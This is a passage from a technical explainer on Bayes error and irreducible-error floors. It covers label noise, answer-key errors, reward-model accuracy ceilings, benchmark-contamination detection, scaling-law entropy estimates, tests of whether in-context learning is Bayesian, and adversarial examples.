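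This quantity is best understood as the lowest possible error in predicting the conference's decision from the average score. Someone who also read the reviews might predict the decision more accurately. Ushio and colleagues describe the quantity as the chance that an ideal reviewer rejects a good paper or accepts a bad one, but the labels record the conference's decisions, and nothing in the data shows which papers were good.

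### Uncertain outcomes, disagreement and wrong answer keys

A score can fall short of 100% because the input leaves the outcome uncertain, the people who supply the labels disagree, or the answer key is wrong. Only the uncertainty of the outcome is irreducible. If a scan does not determine whether a patient will relapse, no model can predict relapse with certainty from the scan alone.

The effect of disagreement depends on what the label is meant to represent. Suppose 80% of people would call a certain message angry, and the label is the answer of one person chosen at random. A model that always answers "angry" for such messages has an expected accuracy of 80%, which is the highest possible.

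| What the label records | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person's answer | 80.0% |
| The majority of three people | 89.6% |
| The majority of five people | 94.2% |
| The majority of the whole population | 100% |

Every row uses the same messages, and collecting more labels for each message raises the ceiling. The missing 20% in the top row is therefore irreducible only if the goal is to predict one unknown person's answer.

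A model loses points for correct answers when the answer key is wrong, and correcting the key restores them. This matters most for the best models. Suppose 3% of the answers in a key are wrong. If a model's true error rate is 40%, only about 4% of its answers marked wrong are actually correct. If its true error rate is 1%, about 75% of them are.

### A model that exposed errors in the reference solutions

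In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked experts for 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with an answer that is easy to check but hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running as an agent with web search and programming tools, solved 49 of them.

Its score was lower at first because several more of its answers disagreed with the reference solutions. Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts, who found subtle mistakes in their own work. In each case, the model's answer matched the corrected solution. With 50 problems, each wrong reference solution lowers a correct model's score by two percentage points, so a few such errors could have been mistaken for a limit on what models can do.

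This kind of check finds a wrong answer in the key only when the model's answer differs from it. If the model makes the same mistake as the expert, the error stays in the key and raises the model's score.

GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem, which asked for a differential equation that produces a given curve. None of the five agents tested solved it. The problem's author started from the equation and so had information that the agents lacked, and Chandra and colleagues concede that the solution involves some play on the terms of the question. Two other questions left conventions unspecified, and the final answer key accepts every convention the agents chose. Such uncertainty comes from the wording of the question, and a clearer question would remove it.

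### Estimating how many labels are wrong

*TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, comes with an estimate of its own label errors. Each label has two sources of evidence, called witnesses. A listener checked a sample of 197 clips and found that the labels were right 99.3% of the time when the witnesses agreed and 93.5% when they did not. Since they agreed on 62.3% of the test set, the overall label accuracy is

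0.623 × 99.3% + 0.377 × 93.5% = 97.1%

The best model's accuracy was 86.1%, so label errors explain only a small part of its distance from 100%. The listener also made mistakes on three clips, where all seven labellers had given the opposite answer and listening again showed that the labellers were correct.

A model that always gave the true answer would score about 97.1% on this test, but another model could score higher because label errors can follow a pattern. If labellers regularly mistake a long pause for the end of a turn, a model trained on their labels can learn to make the same mistake and be marked correct for it. The Bayes predictor for the recorded labels would reproduce every predictable mistake in them.

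### Emotions in text

Emotion labels combine real disagreement with careless answers, and most datasets have too few labels per text to separate the two. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) studies how much the estimated floor depends on the method. Its main dataset, GoEmotions, has 27 emotions plus a neutral class but only 3.4 annotators per text on average.

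With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the raw vote shares give a Bayes error of 25.8%. This is probably too low, because a few annotators often agree by chance on an ambiguous example. A standard correction for small samples gives 39.1%. Removing an estimated fraction of careless labels before using the raw vote shares gives 19.7%.

Inoshita compares these floors with the error of a public classifier based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The estimated irreducible share of the classifier's error ranges from 38% to 103% depending on the estimator, so the classifier can seem to have a lot of room for improvement or none. A share of 103% would mean that the classifier had a lower error than the Bayes risk, so at least some of the estimates must be wrong.

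Inoshita accepts a claim only if it holds for the most cautious estimator, at the cautious end of the 95% confidence interval, and with both coarse and fine emotion classes. To avoid circular reasoning, Inoshita estimates the floor from one group of annotators and scores the classifier against labels from another. The only claim that meets these conditions is that at least about 33% of this classifier's error is irreducible. The irreducible share would be larger for a more accurate classifier.

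Even this floor applies only when the annotator's identity is not one of the model's inputs. Adding it could lower the Bayes risk if some people see anger more readily than others.

### Annotator agreement and reward models

A reward model predicts which of two responses people will prefer, and developers use its scores to train language models. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the usual assumption behind these models, that each label is a random draw from a population's preferences. If a share p of the population prefers the first response, the best predictor matches a random annotator with probability max(p, 1 − p).

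Two random annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is lower than the best predictor's accuracy. If p is 0.8, they agree 68% of the time, while the best predictor is right 80% of the time. Annotator agreement is therefore not an upper limit on a reward model's accuracy. Inoshita cites a 2022 simulation study by Richie and others that reached the same conclusion.

Agreement does limit where the ceiling can be. By the same algebra as the nearest-neighbour interval, if annotators agree with each other at an average rate A, the highest possible accuracy is between

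A and (1 + √(2A − 1))/2

If two people agree on 70% of pairs of responses, the ceiling on accuracy is between 70% and 82%. It is 82% if every pair divides people 82 to 18, and 70% if people are unanimous on 40% of the pairs and evenly divided on the rest. A reward model with 75% accuracy could still improve in the first case, but in the second it would be above the ceiling, which would suggest leaked labels.

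*TripScore* (2025), which evaluates travel plans, uses a formula that assumes every comparison has one right answer. An annotator gives it with probability r and otherwise picks one of the K − 1 wrong answers at random. Two annotators then agree with probability

r² + (1 − r)²/(K − 1)

With three possible answers and 71.7% agreement, r is 0.839. The model agreed with annotators 60.3% of the time, which by the same reasoning implies that it is right 68.9% of the time. The model therefore reaches 0.689/0.839, or 82%, of the human ceiling.

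The formula predicts that three annotators will all agree 59.2% of the time, and they did so 59.0% of the time. But a very different explanation fits almost as well. If 43% of the comparisons have a clear answer and the others divide people evenly between two options, pairwise agreement is again 71.7%, and all three annotators agree 57.5% of the time. The best possible agreement with one annotator is then 71.7% instead of 83.9%, so the ceiling depends heavily on why people disagree.

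*TASTE* (2026) is a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated designs, with five votes per pair. It gives two ceilings on accuracy in predicting the majority vote. The first, 0.741, is the average share of votes for the winning design. The second, 0.767, is the accuracy of a model that is always right when at least four designers agree and guesses when the vote is three to two. The paper treats any accuracy above 0.78 as suspect.

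That threshold is too low. If 69% of all designers would choose the more popular design in each pair, panels of five would produce almost exactly these two figures, 0.74 and 0.77. Yet a model that always chose the more popular design would match the panel's majority 82% of the time, because it would be right more often than chance even when the panel split three to two.

The 0.741 also overstates the accuracy of one designer compared with the other four, which is how the paper describes it, because the winning share includes the designer's own vote. Without that vote, and with ties counted as half, the accuracy in the same example would be about 0.60.

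Soft labels avoid some of these problems. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains reward models on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, four public datasets with several annotations per comparison. One could also estimate the Bayes error from such data, but the estimates would be too low with only a few votes per comparison.

### Adding a known floor to a benchmark

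Once a benchmark's answers are public, they can end up in a model's training data. *CapBencher*, a method presented at the ICML conference in 2026, makes such leaks detectable by giving the benchmark a known Bayes risk. The benchmark's creators rewrite each question to have several correct answers, then publish only one, chosen at random. For example, "What is 7 × 8?" could become "Work out 7 × 8, then add either 0 or 1". Both 56 and 57 are correct, but the published key contains only one of them.

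A model that has not seen the key cannot know which answer the creators chose. With two valid answers per question, its expected score is at most 50%, however capable it is. On 1,000 questions the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5/1000) = 0.016

or 1.6 percentage points. A score of 60% is more than six standard errors above the ceiling, and the chance of reaching it by luck is below one in a billion. It is therefore strong evidence that the model, or someone tuning it, has had access to the key.

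A score below the ceiling does not rule out a leak. If a model has memorised some of the published answers but can solve only 60% of the other questions, the memorised answers first have to make up for the questions it can't solve. The table shows how much of a 1,000-question key a model must memorise before its expected score reaches the alarm level, which is set so that a model that has memorised none of the key exceeds it at most about 5% of the time.

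| Valid answers per question | Ceiling | Alarm level | Share memorised, model that solves everything | Share memorised, model that solves 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 52.6% | 5% | 32% |
| 5 | 20% | 22.1% | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 10% | 11.6% | 2% | 6% |

Having more valid answers per question makes the alarm more sensitive, but it also makes honest models harder to compare. A ten-percentage-point difference on the original questions shrinks to five points with two valid answers and to one point with ten.

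The choice of answer must also be random. If the creators chose by hand and picked the lower number 60% of the time, a model that always gave the lower number would score 60% without any leak.

The method accurately detected overfitting to the test set in experiments across a range of benchmarks, models, training methods and leakage scenarios. The modified benchmarks also ranked models in the same order as the originals. An earlier workshop paper, *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers*, reported similar success at detecting contaminated training data. The test requires only a model's answers, so outsiders can apply it without access to the weights or training data.

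### The floor for predicting text

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. The model is trained with log loss, so the floor is the conditional entropy of the next token given that text. The excess above the floor is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's forecast from the true distribution.

Like classification error, a language model's loss on new text gives only an upper bound on the floor, because a long passage rarely occurs twice with different continuations. In 1951 Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of an English text. From their guesses with 100 letters of context, he estimated the entropy at between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter.

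Researchers now usually estimate the floor from scaling laws, which they get by fitting curves to the losses of models of different sizes. The early curves had no floor. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted pure power laws, which tend to zero as models grow, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, but noted that the trend must eventually level off because language has positive entropy.

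Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, added a constant to the power law. They interpreted the constant as the entropy of the data and the power-law term as the divergence. By this measure, billion-parameter models were nearly perfect at predicting 8-by-8-pixel images.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a curve with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

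L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The constant E is the predicted loss of a model of unlimited size trained on unlimited data. Their fit gave E = 1.69 nats per token, where a nat is 1.44 bits. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered much of the data from a figure in the original paper and found that the published curve fitted it poorly. Their own fit gave E = 1.82. The table applies both curves to Chinchilla, the original paper's main model, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

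| Fit | Floor E | Predicted loss | Predicted excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 1.97 | 0.16 |

The predicted losses differ by only 2%, but the estimated excess falls by more than a third. The estimate of the floor is uncertain because no model in the data is close to the floor, so a small change in the exponents α and β changes the estimate a lot. For a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the 2022 curve predicts a loss of 1.80, which is below the refit's estimate of the floor.

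### What else the constant depends on

The constant depends on the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. If a token averages four characters, 1.69 nats per token is 0.61 bits per character. At five characters per token, the same text and quality of prediction would give 2.11 nats per token. Floors from different tokenisers can therefore be compared only after they are converted to a common unit, such as bits per character or per byte.

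The floor also depends on the text. Suppose a training set is half computer code, with an entropy of 1.0 nats per token, and half prose, with 2.4. The floor is 1.7. If the share of code rises to three quarters, the floor falls to 1.35, although neither the code nor the prose has become more predictable. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) used a curve with E = 1.87 for models trained on C4, a public collection of web text. The difference from 1.69 does not show which collection is more predictable, because the fits also differ.

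Even if the fit were perfect, E might not equal the entropy of text. E includes any error that remains as N and D grow, such as the extra loss from a context window too short to include an earlier chapter, so it is the limit for only one family of models and one training method.

A constant from 2022 cannot serve as the floor for a model trained in 2026 with a different tokeniser and different text. After pretraining, developers also train chatbots to give helpful answers, which can increase their loss on ordinary text while making them more useful. The entropy of text is therefore a benchmark for the pretrained model, not for the finished chatbot.

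## What does a small gap leave undecided?

A small gap to the Bayes predictor means that a network's forecasts are nearly as good as possible on average, for one distribution and one loss. The network may still reach those forecasts without computing a posterior, and it may fail completely on rare inputs. If the labels are systematically wrong, the network will learn to reproduce the errors.

### Equal forecasts from different posteriors

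A single forecast does not identify the posterior behind it, but a series of forecasts can. Suppose one observer is certain that a coin is fair, and another thinks its bias is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss. If it lands heads, the first observer still forecasts 0.5 for the next toss, while the second forecasts 0.68.

In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) use this fact to recover a network's implied posterior. They let the network continue a sequence by drawing each symbol from its own forecast. The share of heads in a long continuation is then one draw from the implied posterior over the bias. The first observer's continuations would all have about 50% heads, while each of the second's would have about 20% or about 80%.

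The recovered posterior closely matched the exact one for a transformer trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases. For a transformer trained on only eight regression tasks, it matched on prompts from those tasks, but on a prompt from a new task it matched neither the posterior for the eight tasks nor the one for the wider population. Aswadi and colleagues do not know whether the mismatch comes from the network or the method, because the method assumes that order stops mattering in the sequences the network generates.

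Even if a network's predictions exactly match the Bayes-optimal ones, this doesn't show how the network computes them. A program that counts heads and tails and applies add-one smoothing would make the same predictions as a Bayesian with a uniform prior, without storing a distribution over the coin's possible biases.

### The martingale test

When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian forecast has the martingale property: it does not change on average when the predictor generates extra data for itself. Given observations z₁, …, z_n, the forecast for the next observation must equal the forecast for any later one:

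p(Z_(n+1) = z | z₁, …, z_n) = p(Z_(n+k) = z | z₁, …, z_n)

For the coin with bias 0.2 or 0.8, the optimal forecast after one head is 0.68. If the predictor then generates another head, its forecast rises to 0.765, and if it generates a tail, the forecast falls to 0.5. The average forecast is still 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.68. A predictor that always outputs 0.5 also keeps the same forecast on average, so this property does not prove that a predictor is Bayesian.

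In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied the test to language models released between 2020 and 2023, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-4. They showed each model a list of observations and let it continue the list many times. They checked whether the generated values drifted on average, and whether earlier values predicted later changes. To set the range of acceptable results, they ran a Bayesian model through the same procedure.

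| Data | Observations shown | Values generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the range, with GPT-4 the main exception |
| Coin tosses | 50 | 100 | More frequent violations |
| Normally distributed numbers | 100 | 50 | Clear violations by every model except GPT-3.5 |
| Patient records in words | 80 | 40 | Violations by both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

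Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Their results rule out exact Bayesian inference, but that is a strict standard, especially for long continuations, because small errors accumulate, as they point out. A model with a 1% chance of making an error at each step has a 22% chance of making at least one within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. *Position* (2025), a paper on prior-fitted networks, reports a slight violation even in networks trained to approximate a posterior predictive. The spread of the networks' forecasts shrank over the first few generated values and then stabilised.

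Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models violate the property but argue that what matters is the cost in log loss. Suppose the correct forecast is 0.5, and a model forecasts 0.4 or 0.6 depending on the order of the examples. This is a large violation, yet it costs only 0.029 bits. After 256 examples, the 14-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5 had an excess log loss of 0.011 bits with two symbols and 0.022 bits with four. (They first mixed 1% of a uniform forecast into the model's own.)

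With 256 examples, however, predicting from the observed frequencies works almost as well as using the Bayes predictor, so the small gap is weak evidence for Bayesian inference in particular. Four examples of a four-symbol source give a more informative comparison. The 7-billion-parameter model's forecasts, averaged over orderings, were then 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the observed frequencies. They were about as close to the add-one smoothing forecast as to that Bayesian forecast, and add-one smoothing is itself Bayesian under a different prior.

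In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in context. Its average forecast drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The martingale property requires a stable average, but a stable average does not prove that the property holds or that the answers are right. On one set of commonsense questions, forecasts from these long runs were right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when the model answered once. Starting each run with five of the model's ordinary answers restored the accuracy to 78%. Kim and colleagues also reduced the drift by further training, but they note that making a model's forecasts coherent does not correct its biases or factual errors.

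### Reading a posterior from the activations

Other researchers look for the posterior in a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a forecast. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on hidden Markov models. Such a source moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. The optimal predictor tracks the belief state, the posterior probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Let η be the belief state, written as a row of probabilities, and let T^(x) contain the probability of each move that emits x. After the symbol x, the belief state becomes

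η′ = ηT^(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT^(x))

One source in the paper repeats the pattern 0, 1, and a random bit. Someone who starts at an unknown point and sees 0 and then 1 knows that the random bit comes next. After 1 and then 0, the next symbol is equally likely to be the pattern's fixed 0 or its fixed 1. The next-symbol forecast gives 0 and 1 equal probability in both cases, but the symbol after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 25% chance of being 0 in the second. The belief state therefore contains information that the next-symbol forecast lacks.

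Shai and colleagues used a linear probe, a linear regression that predicts the belief state from the network's activations. For one three-state source, theory predicts that the belief states form a fractal, and the probe recovered this fractal from the last layer. The probe worked on inputs left out of the regression and failed when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs. In another source, many of the 36 belief states share a next-symbol forecast. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-symbol forecasts (R² = 0.31). For this source, the probe needed the activations of all layers together.

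*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) extends the theory to intermediate activations and interprets attention as a way of moving information between belief states. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues tested six open language models on prompts of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov models. Probes at the best layer had an R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

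A high R² shows that a linear formula can extract the belief state from the activations, but not that the network uses the belief state or even represents one. For the coin with bias 0.2 or 0.8, the log odds in favour of 0.8 are the number of heads minus the number of tails, times log 4. A linear probe could therefore recover the log odds perfectly from a network that stored only this difference. High R² values can also arise for other reasons. In three of the four families that Balcells and colleagues studied, probes did surprisingly well even on sequences where each symbol depended on at most the one before.

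Changing the activations is a stronger test, because it can show whether the network uses the information. Balcells and colleagues replaced the part of the activations that encoded the belief state with the encoding of a different one. The models' forecasts moved towards those implied by the new belief state, but inserting a random belief state did not move them towards the same target. Chlon and colleagues found something similar for counts of zeros and ones. Copying the relevant part of the activations from one prompt to another transferred 85% to 88% of the difference between the model's outputs for the two prompts, while copying random parts of the same size transferred none.

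These experiments show that the models use information closely related to the posterior. They leave open whether a model uses the part of the belief state that matters only for later symbols, since the next-symbol forecast is a linear function of the belief state. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which extends the approach to interacting agents, cites a 2024 warning that models can pass standard tests for a world model and still have an incoherent internal state.

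### Rare failures under a small average

Suppose a classifier matches the Bayes classifier on 999 inputs in a thousand and is always wrong on the remaining one, where the right answer is certain. Its excess error is only 0.001, so if the Bayes error is 5%, the classifier's error is 5.1%.

An ordinary test would probably miss this failure, even though a system that answered a billion queries like the test inputs would fail on a million of them. A random test set of 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of containing none of the affected inputs. A set of 10,000 would contain about ten, but ten extra errors are hard to notice when the total is about 500 and typically varies by 22 from one test set to another.

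The average does limit how common large failures can be, because the excess risk is never negative at any input. By Markov's inequality, an average of 0.001 means that at most 1% of inputs have an excess of 0.1 or more. Log loss gives more weight to confident mistakes. Giving the true answer a probability of 1/1,024 produces a loss of 10 bits, so with an average gap of 0.001 bits, this can happen on at most one input in 10,000.

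A small gap does not limit what a predictor does on inputs that never occur under the distribution. The students in the earlier example study between 0 and 40 hours a week. Two classifiers that agree on that range have the same risk even if one predicts failure for everyone above 40 hours and the other predicts a pass, because the average includes no such students.

### Small changes that fool an optimal classifier

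An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to change a classifier's answer. The altered input may be very unlikely under the original distribution, so the average risk may not reflect the failure. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) limits the term to changes that lead to a wrong answer, and explains that a Bayes classifier can have adversarial examples when the distribution does not cover every possible input.

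Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, count any change in the prediction as a successful attack and ask when the Bayes classifier itself is vulnerable. If two Gaussian classes have the same small variance in every direction, the optimal boundary lies halfway between their means, and almost every input is far from it, however many dimensions there are. But if one class is extremely narrow in some direction and the other is not, the optimal boundary lies very close to the narrow class.

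For example, suppose two equally common classes on a line are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations of 0.01 and 1. The Bayes classifier assigns an input to the narrow class only if it is within 0.030 of zero. Its error is 1.3%, but shifting any input from the narrow class by slightly more than 0.030 can change the prediction. Widening the boundary to 0.5 would make the narrow class much safer from such shifts but raise the error to 19%, so the vulnerability here comes from maximising accuracy.

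Richardson and Weiss then tested whether trained networks are vulnerable only when the Bayes classifier is. They fitted mixtures of Gaussians to photographs of faces and to handwritten digits, and sampled artificial images for 15 classification tasks. Because they knew the distributions, they could compute the Bayes classifier. They made the variances symmetric so that only clearly visible changes would fool it. The table gives the average size of the change needed to fool a classifier that tells smiling from unsmiling faces. Changes below about 1.5 were almost invisible.

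| Classifier | Average change needed |
|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 3.14 |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | 2.23 |
| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.58 |

The convolutional networks were accurate but vulnerable on all 15 tasks. Training on up to a million images did not help, and neither did changing the network's width or depth. Since the Bayes classifier and the Gaussian-kernel machine were robust on the same tasks, neither the data nor the high dimension made the weakness unavoidable. The evidence is less clear for real photographs, where the optimum is unknown. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the Gaussian-kernel machine was more robust than the network, but its accuracy was about 7% lower.

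A classifier with no excess risk can still be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) considers inputs that vary in only k of d dimensions. A linear classifier's weights in the other d − k dimensions don't affect its risk, so many classifiers are Bayes-optimal, and gradient descent can leave these weights at their random starting values. An attacker who can alter those dimensions can change the prediction with a perturbation of order 1/√(d − k), which shrinks as the number of unused dimensions grows.

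### Accurate predictions of biased labels

The Bayes predictor is optimal for the recorded labels, whether or not they are true. Suppose 60% of patients with a certain kind of scan have a fracture, but doctors miss 30% of these fractures and never report one that is absent. Only 42% of the scans are labeled "fracture", so the Bayes classifier for the labels predicts "no fracture" for all of them. It disagrees with 42% of the labels, the lowest possible rate, but it is wrong about 60% of the patients. A classifier that always predicted "fracture" would be wrong about only 40% of them.

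Random mistakes are less harmful. If doctors instead reversed 20% of their labels at random, 56% of the scans would have the label "fracture", and the best prediction would still be correct. Collecting more opinions averages out independent mistakes but does not remove one that all the doctors share. Correcting a shared mistake requires outside evidence, such as follow-up examinations. If those showed that doctors miss 30% of these fractures, dividing 0.42 by 0.7 would recover the true probability of 0.6.

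The same problem affects language models. A model with no gap on a collection of web text would repeat a popular misconception as often as people write it in similar contexts.

### Predictions that a network can fail

Tasks with a known source avoid the problem of biased labels, because the experimenter defines the truth. The Bayes predictor also gives a forecast for every sequence, so researchers can test many predictions besides the average loss, including the fractal that Shai and colleagues found. Feder and Urbanke calculated how the Bayes predictor would respond to permuted labels, changed sources, unfamiliar symbols and opportunities for copying. A network with a small average gap could have failed any of these tests.

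The Bayes forecast depends on the sequence only through certain statistics, such as transition counts, which suggests a mechanism to look for inside the network. Attention could select and add up the relevant observations, and the feedforward layers could convert the totals into a forecast.

Feder and Urbanke also derive predictions for language models. For example, they expect part of the extra loss on text unlike the training data to remain however long the prompt is. They expect the correspondence with the Bayes predictor to fail when the training data are not fresh draws from a stable family of sources, because there is then no such predictor for the network to match.
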